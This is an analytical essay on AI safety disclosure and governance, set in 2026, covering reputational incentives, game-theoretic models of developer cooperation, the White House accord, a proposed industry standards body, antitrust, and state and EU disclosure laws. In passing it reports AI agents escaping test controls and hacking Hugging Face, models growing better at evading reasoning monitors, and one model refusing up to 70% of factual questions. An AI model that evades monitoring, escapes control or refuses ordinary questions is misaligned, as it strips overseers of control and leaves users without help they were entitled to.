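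OpenAI kept selling Astra, and its share of Ramp's customers rose by 1.12 percentage points that month, faster than the market as a whole. Davies and Bearman, who proposed the indicators for monitoring a model's reasoning, conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to keep models easy to monitor. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

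One release supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI published the bad news on launch day, so critics could influence only later models, and two months is a short time to redesign one. Customers who cared also had no obvious alternative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", according to Davies and Bearman. If every leading developer reports a decline, customers cannot reward any of them for avoiding it.

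### Whether developers pay for candour

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Casar (2026) and other members of Congress asked for its logs and for details of any negligence. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, said it revealed significant security errors, and made further demands.

Some of the criticism, however, was about incidents OpenAI had not disclosed. Senator Blumenthal cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known of this by June, and Blumenthal asked why it had not disclosed such incidents. Hugging Face had detected the break-in before OpenAI announced it, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long.

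Whether a developer benefits from candour depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find out anyway. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer 10 in legal work, staff time and bad publicity, and that it would lose 40 if someone exposed a cover-up. Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above 25%. The developer would report a break-in at another company, which the victim may notice, but not an unnoticed filter failure with a 5% chance of coming to light. It would report the filter failure only if the loss from an exposed cover-up exceeded 200 or the cost of reporting fell below 2.

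So far, companies that are candid about safety seem to have faced mostly letters, headlines and extra work for staff, since Ramp's figures show no large loss of customers. Specialist readers sometimes reward honesty, as when thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement "rather than dodging". Such praise may help a company recruit researchers, but few customers will see it.

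Readers can also penalise a developer for searching thoroughly. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One checks 80% of its records and finds eight, and the other checks 20% and finds two. If both publish only these counts, the more careful developer appears four times as dangerous. If each also reports how much it checked, readers can estimate that both had ten incidents. Anthropic gave such a figure when it reported its models' three break-ins. A legal duty to report incidents would need to require this figure from every developer, or those that searched least would still appear safest.

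## Agreements among developers to disclose and be audited

Although customers have not left careless developers in large numbers, developers do act on what they learn about each other. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have some safety rules that depend on what other companies do. If each prefers to be careful as long as the others are, an agreement to publish evidence and accept audits could change how they all behave, even if no customer pays more for safety.

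### When confidence in a rival is enough

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or careless without seeing the other's choice. The table shows invented payoffs for one of them, which count everything it cares about, including profit and the risk of accidents.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 3 | 2 |

Each developer earns the most if both are careful. If only one is careful, it falls behind and may still be harmed by an accident at its rival, so it earns nothing. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be.

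Let x be the chance that the rival is careful. A careful developer then earns 4x on average, and a careless one earns 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x. Being careful pays if

4x > 2 + x,

which means that x must be above two-thirds. If both developers put x at a half, being careful earns 2 and being careless earns 2.5. Both will then be careless and end up with 2, although they could have had 4.

Credible disclosure can give a developer enough confidence that its rival is careful to make being careful the better choice. Suppose an evaluator passes every careful developer but also mistakenly passes 20% of careless ones. If the rival passes, x, the probability that it is careful, rises from 50% to 83%, which is high enough. If the evaluator passed 60% of careless developers, x would rise only to 63%, which is too low.

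A promise alone does much less, because a careless developer also gains if its rival is careful, earning 3 instead of 2, and so has a reason to promise care whatever it intends to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about such games in 1990. After Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Developers that planned to keep racing could also have expressed support.

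Developers in a larger group also find it harder to be confident that all the others will be careful. Suppose a developer has five rivals that decide independently, and one careless rival does as much damage as five. Being careful is then in the developer's interest only if it thinks each rival is more than 92% likely to be careful.

### When only a penalty helps

The payoff for being careless alone might instead be 5 rather than 3, for example because the winner would be the first to automate AI research. A developer would then get 5 rather than 4 by being careless if its rival is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival is careless. Each developer therefore does better by being careless, even if it fully trusts the other to be careful.

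Disclosure without a penalty fails in the second game and can even hurt the developer that discloses. In the first game, a developer that proves it is careful gives its rival a reason to be careful too, because the rival then earns 4 instead of 3. In the second game, the rival earns 5 by being careless, and the careful developer gets nothing.

A penalty can turn the second game back into the first. If a careless developer expects to lose D on average, whatever its rival does, being careful is the better choice when x is above 2 − D. With D = 1.5, x must be above a half. If outsiders catch carelessness one time in ten, the penalty must be 15 to make the average loss 1.5. A D below 1 is too small to work, because a developer that is careless alone would still earn more than 4.

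Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the conditions for cooperation between AI companies more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is high trust, which corresponds to x. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the first game, and improving any one of them by a single unit lowers the confidence that a developer needs from two-thirds to a half:

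| Factor | What it means | Change in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Companies gain more if all cooperate | Both careful: 4 to 5 |
| Low exposure | A company loses less if it cooperates alone | Careful alone: 0 to 1 |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by exploiting the others | Careless alone: 3 to 2 |
| Shared downside | Companies suffer more if none cooperates | Both careless: 2 to 1 |

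In the second game, the developers can sustain mutual care only if the shared upside grows or the advantage of being careless shrinks. Either change can make mutual care, currently worth 4, a better choice than carelessness, currently worth 5. An agreement that only increases trust would work in the first game but fail in the second.

Nobody knows which game frontier developers are playing, and it may change as the prize grows. Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles the first game when risk is moderate. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor is careful, which suggests that it sees itself in the first game too, though it has not had to give anything up to keep that promise so far.

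### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text, much of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
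- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and leaves open what auditors should test. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody can prove false. They use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to develop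 standards. The former negotiator considers it more important that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. In the game, this means the payoff of 5 stays the same.

The accord also does not require a company to publish any result. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. A customer who never sees a report has little reason to be more confident in the technology, although the text promises, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, that these steps will give customers and the public that confidence. Rivals don't see the reports either, so if Google's auditor found that Google had been exemplary, Anthropic's estimate of x would not change unless Google chose to publish the finding.

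*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to their first deadlines two months later. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the boards is looser. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to convene board committees by the same date. The public would get the plan, but still no findings. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist.

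Each company also picks its own auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this as a way to avoid government licensing. But the factories in Gujarat also picked their own auditors, who left most violations out of their reports. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Such a fee would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rule that its embedded evaluators must not depend on it financially, if the rule covers Accenture's work. Accenture would depend on the fee less than a nonprofit would, because it earns about $70 billion a year.

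Even an agreement this weak could change practices at the least careful signatories. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already operates all four layers. This is doubtful for xAI, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence in mid-2026 that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI creates one by the deadline, the accord will have achieved more there than at Anthropic. The Cato Institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that broke its public promise.

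The accord doesn't cover every company whose carelessness matters. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed, and the Cato Institute points out that a new frontier developer could ignore the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg said "this is a start" at the signing.

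The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that France announced on 9 November, goes further on publication. Developers would disclose their models' capabilities, limits and risks, and allow some independent testing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Rivals could then learn something about each other, at least if companies do not decide for themselves which results are sensitive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

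### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea comes from a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, which proposed an organisation funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

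*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the most detailed account of the proposed authority's functions. The authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. CAISI, a US government centre, already tests some models, but some planners doubt it has enough resources.

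The companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The administration then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first. The planners do not expect the first companies the authority assesses to include Meta or many developers of openly downloadable models. The authority could cover them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which it would set. Its membership rules remain undecided.

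Without government involvement, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Government supervision | A federal agency, the SEC, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Not set out |
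| Public record | A free database of brokers' disciplinary histories | Incident-reporting rules planned |

A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business, but an AI developer outside the planned Standards Authority could keep selling its models. Expulsion would therefore hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) both report that the plan still had no defined means of enforcement.

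Paying auditors through a central body, as in the Gujarat experiment, could make them more independent, but if three founders supplied most of the budget, they could still agree to cut it. Staff may also have conflicts of interest. The planners considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser. If she took the role and METR sought accreditation, she would be advising the organisation that decides whether to grant it.

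### Developers that test each other

In a more direct arrangement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models refused less often but made more mistakes.

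A rival developer has the expertise to test a model well and, unlike an auditor that depends on its client, benefits from finding faults rather than overlooking them. But a rival may exaggerate the faults, or two companies may go easy on each other because each expects the same in return. Publishing the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them would limit both problems.

Such an exchange can increase x only for behaviour that shows up in the model. OpenAI could have found that Larkfield's Heron helps with biological weapons, but not that the specialists had stopped after nine days. Larkfield is very unlikely to let a competitor read its internal records, so an independent evaluator would still have to do that part of the check.

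### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. By 1989, the association had made the programme a condition of membership. Like the White House accord, the programme did not at first require a published verdict on each company. It was weaker in requiring no outside certification, whereas the accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

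In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used emissions data from about 3,600 American facilities between 1987 and 1996 to test whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their lines of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. The industry's trade association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow its codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following them.

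A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by other companies, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled three to four years of normal progress. The companies reported their own emissions, so a programme that led members to report more honestly could also make their pollution appear higher, but more honest reporting would have to account for a large difference.

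The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 70%. Perhaps the codes helped companies do what was already in their interest, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant and brings inspectors, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. By that logic, a voluntary AI agreement would do more to stop models from hijacking customers' accounts than to protect strangers from biological weapons.

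The association began to require certification by outside auditors in 2005, after the years that these two studies cover. Another programme, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, also requires outside audits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American facilities that joined it reduced their emissions more than facilities that did not. ISO 14001 auditors check how a company manages its environmental effects and need not publish their findings, so even private audits may help. But these facilities also faced government inspectors and had to report their emissions to a public register. An AI developer under a purely voluntary accord faces less outside pressure.

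Membership can also attract the wrong companies. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes and concluded that such programmes tend to attract heavier polluters unless they have explicit sanctions. If customers trust every member of the Standards Authority equally, companies with more to hide gain more by joining.

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on safety rules risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat deals to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, but they usually judge a common safety standard by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition.

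An agreement between competitors can violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by six weeks might face the same objection, since it would restrict what they sell.

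The risk therefore depends heavily on what developers agree about:

| What developers do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each publishes its own test results, without an agreement | Very low |
| They agree on how to measure and report a danger | Low, if rivals can take part |
| They agree on a safety threshold that a model must meet before release | Higher, because it can keep a rival's model off the market |
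| They exchange launch dates or agree to slow down together | High |

Disclosure is therefore among the easiest kinds of cooperation to defend. It can also partly substitute for a forbidden agreement, because a developer that sees convincing evidence that a rival is being careful can decide on its own to be careful too.

Companies have little official guidance on how far competitors may collaborate. In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject, which had described some arrangements as legally safe. In 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The article mentions a scholarly complaint about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives members exclusive access to a powerful model so that they can find security flaws. Sharing the model widely might help attackers, but exclusivity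 also favours the members' businesses.

A government can remove much of the antitrust risk by supervising the agreement. Courts have exempted some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust law because the SEC oversees it closely. As currently planned, the Standards Authority would have no such protection. If a standards organisation follows an open and balanced process, a 2004 law reduces the damages it may have to pay, but the law does not protect the companies that take part. Amodei has asked the government to loosen antitrust restrictions for work on AI safety.

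### Whether incumbents write rules against newcomers

That request alarmed Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who said it "should raise red flags" (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Gomez had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them, and Cohere later signed the Paris call.

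The same compliance cost burdens small developers more than large ones. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue of around $35 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. AI Central adds that established developers could persuade lawmakers to adopt the White House accord's four layers, which those developers largely operate already but newcomers would have to build from nothing.

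Incumbents have abused safety standards before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic ones. They recruited new members for a fire-safety association and paid for them to attend its annual meeting, where the recruits voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes in the national electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a steel company could be liable under antitrust law for this. The founders of a Standards Authority would face a similar temptation if it let them decide which models are "frontier".

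The usual reply is that a rule can be limited to the most capable models, so a start-up with a weak model would pay nothing. A start-up that trains a frontier model from scratch probably spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, so $20 million would not keep it out of the market. Its model would also be as dangerous as an established company's, however small the developer. The reply is less convincing for firms that cheaply adapt a powerful model someone else has published. A standard could require the original developer to do most of the testing, and these firms to test only what they have changed.

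The accord hardly burdens anyone, since newcomers can ignore it. The charge that incumbents use safety rules against competitors is about a future law, and incumbents disagree on what that law should be. Meta and Nvidia opposed the government-backed standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's lobbying also fits the charge imperfectly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises the company for circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Such a bill would spare both Anthropic and newcomers those duties, so it looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules than to use them against competitors.

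## Disclosure required by law

Signing an accord is voluntary, but the largest developers are now legally required to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. California has required them to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026, and New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The four sets of rules

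California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) shares much of its wording with the amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and with Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In Europe, the AI Act sets general duties, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Kodama and Chen (2026) report in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

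In the table, a "large" developer is one that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to large ones | Same | Same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
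| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only regulators receive | Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
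| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | External evaluators for new models, unless a model is at least as safe as an earlier one |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
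| Dates | In force since January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, whereas signatories of the European code must report such a theft within five days. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have qualified.

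### What a legal duty adds

A legal duty could force even the two silent developers in the earlier example to reveal how safe they are. The American laws only partly achieve this, because they do not prescribe a measure of safety. A large developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and internal use, but it chooses its own thresholds and tests.

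A large developer must also comply with whatever framework it publishes. If Larkfield were large enough and had promised four weeks of testing in its framework, stopping after nine days would be a violation. Larkfield could avoid this by promising only "appropriate" testing. It could also shorten the promised period just before releasing Heron, since it would have 30 days to publish the change and a justification. Readers might then learn of the shorter period only after the model was on sale.

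The laws also make lying riskier, because all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Larkfield's system card says that experts tested Heron but omits that they tested an earlier version for nine days. A court could find that statement misleading even though it is accurate. Anthropic's mistaken "very low" risk rating would be harder to punish, because the company had not noticed that its filters were off.

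Finally, rivals have to bear some of the same costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because frontier developers operate their models throughout the country. A shared standard equalises the cost of writing reports better than the cost of safety work, because a developer with a vague framework has promised less and can comply at lower cost.

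Mining provides some evidence that mandatory disclosure changes conduct. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that file financial reports with the SEC, the federal securities regulator, to include their mines' safety records, which were already public elsewhere. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Including the records in financial reports reduced citations for violations by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners did real safety work. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings changed in response to the information, so investors had probably overlooked it before.

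The requirement followed an explosion that killed 29 miners, and companies that file with the SEC may have come under more pressure for other reasons. The records came from government inspectors, while AI developers write their own reports. The study therefore provides stronger support for putting verified safety findings where investors will read them than for the current AI laws as a whole.

### Whether a $1 million fine is enough

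As before, a fine deters a developer only if the chance of discovery, d, times the loss, L, exceeds the saving, k. Suppose a developer with $35 billion in annual revenue, about as much as Anthropic has, can release a model three weeks early by cutting its tests short. Assume that the new model raises revenue by 5%, that nearly all of the increase is profit, and that sales lost to a delay would never be recovered.

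The developer earns about $673 million a week, so the shortcut gains it $34 million a week, or $101 million over three weeks. For a $1 million fine to outweigh this, d would have to exceed 101, which is impossible for a probability. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would cancel only about five hours' worth of the gain.

| Largest fine | Compared with the gain of $101 million | Chance of discovery needed |
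|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 1% | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation: $3 million | 3% | Impossible |
| New York before its amendment, repeat violation: $30 million | 30% | Impossible |
| EU: 3% of revenue, or $1.05 billion | About ten times as large | 9.6% |

The 5% is a guess, but the result for the state fines hardly depends on it. If discovery were certain, a $1 million fine would outweigh the gain from the three weeks only if the new model raised revenue by less than 0.05%. At 5%, even a developer just above the $500 million threshold would gain $1.4 million from the three weeks. It would gain $0.96 million from a two-week shortcut, so d would have to be above 96% for the fine to outweigh the gain.

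New York's lawmakers moved further away from a fine that could deter a large company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The European fine grows with revenue, so the required d is 9.6% for any developer large enough for the 3% limit to apply. But regulators rarely impose the maximum on a first offence, and a lower fine would require a higher d.

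The chance of discovering a violation of SB 53 is probably low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 makes whistleblowing safer. If an employee who assesses safety risks shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not protect an employee merely for speaking to one.

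Illinois's audits should raise d considerably. The auditor will see unredacted documents, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations from the rules. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses its own auditor and can prohibit note-taking. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

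A $1 million fine would not be enough to deter a company from skipping work, even if audits always found it. Deterrence has to come from what happens after the company publishes the audit report, which it must do within 30 days. At d = 10%, the total loss would have to exceed about $1 billion to outweigh the $101 million gain. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose that much when the share price falls by 0.1%. Lawsuits by customers, victims or investors could also cost far more than a fine, and a court could order the company to change how it works.

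### Enforcement so far

SB 53 holds developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves, so a developer can benefit from unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

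California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its testing practices and the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims are based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

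The case also concerns how much a company must tell an investigator. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one that it commissioned, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

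One likely reason to use the older laws is that they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines when its disclosure rules are broken. In the current case, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that Bonta is asking for monitoring, secure testing environments and $2,500 per violation. The per-violation penalty matters only if the court counts a great many violations. A $1 billion total would require 400,000 violations, which might be possible if each misled customer counted separately.

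Consumer-protection law can make false safety claims risky for companies, even when the claims are voluntary. Used alone, it also gives companies a reason to say less, because a company that has promised nothing is harder to accuse of deception. A legal duty to publish safety information limits their ability to avoid risk this way.

Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it. When California approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, it obtained binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an agreement can be more specific than a statute,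 but it does not place the same burden on rivals.

### One framework for the law and another in practice

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as proof that a developer will, if necessary, file one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says the compliance framework largely evolved from practices it had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, incidents and the security of model weights.

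If the state can fine a company for breaking any promise in its legal framework, the company will understandably want to include only promises it is sure to keep and put its more ambitious plans in a separate document. Requiring a single document might lead it to drop those plans. But with two documents, readers may assume that the state can enforce the stricter one when it can enforce only the weaker one.

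Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires may protect a developer less than it appears to. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the state could argue that a voluntary policy counts as a framework. The ban on misleading statements also applies wherever a developer makes them. If Larkfield promised four weeks of testing only in its voluntary policy, it might lawfully break the promise, but it would violate the ban if it later claimed to have kept it.

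Companies also give different accounts to regulators and the public. Pao, Brien and Quinn warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that investors could use the confidential account to show that the public one was false. Their main precedent is a lawsuit against Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed after comparing the two accounts.

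Suppose Larkfield tells a regulator that its monitor covers 40% of internal activity, while its chief executive tells investors that the company monitors all of it. If the share price fell after an accident, investors could cite the report to the regulator as evidence that Larkfield knew this was false. State law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so investors would probably have to obtain them through a lawsuit. The threat of such lawsuits became more relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

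The same liability can make public statements less useful. In the Cruise case, the court let investors challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not the looser phrase "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public and to be wary of words such as "all" and "every". This advice is legally sensible, but outsiders need the precise terms it discourages. A law can counter this only by specifying which facts a company must publish.

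### Who escapes

In the three states, a developer with revenue below $500 million can train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework or risk assessment. It only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes any dangerous models trained with less computing. This gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

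Developers of downloadable models are covered if they meet the thresholds, because releasing a model for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. People who later modify the model are usually not covered. In New York, the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Someone who removes the safeguards from a powerful model may therefore not be required to disclose anything.

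Disclosure laws are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. The New York law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no staff or assets in the United States, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Even a large American developer can keep much of its work out of public view. The state laws do not require a public report on a model that the developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". Regulators receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public will get only anonymised totals of incidents. California's first report of these totals is due by 1 January 2027.

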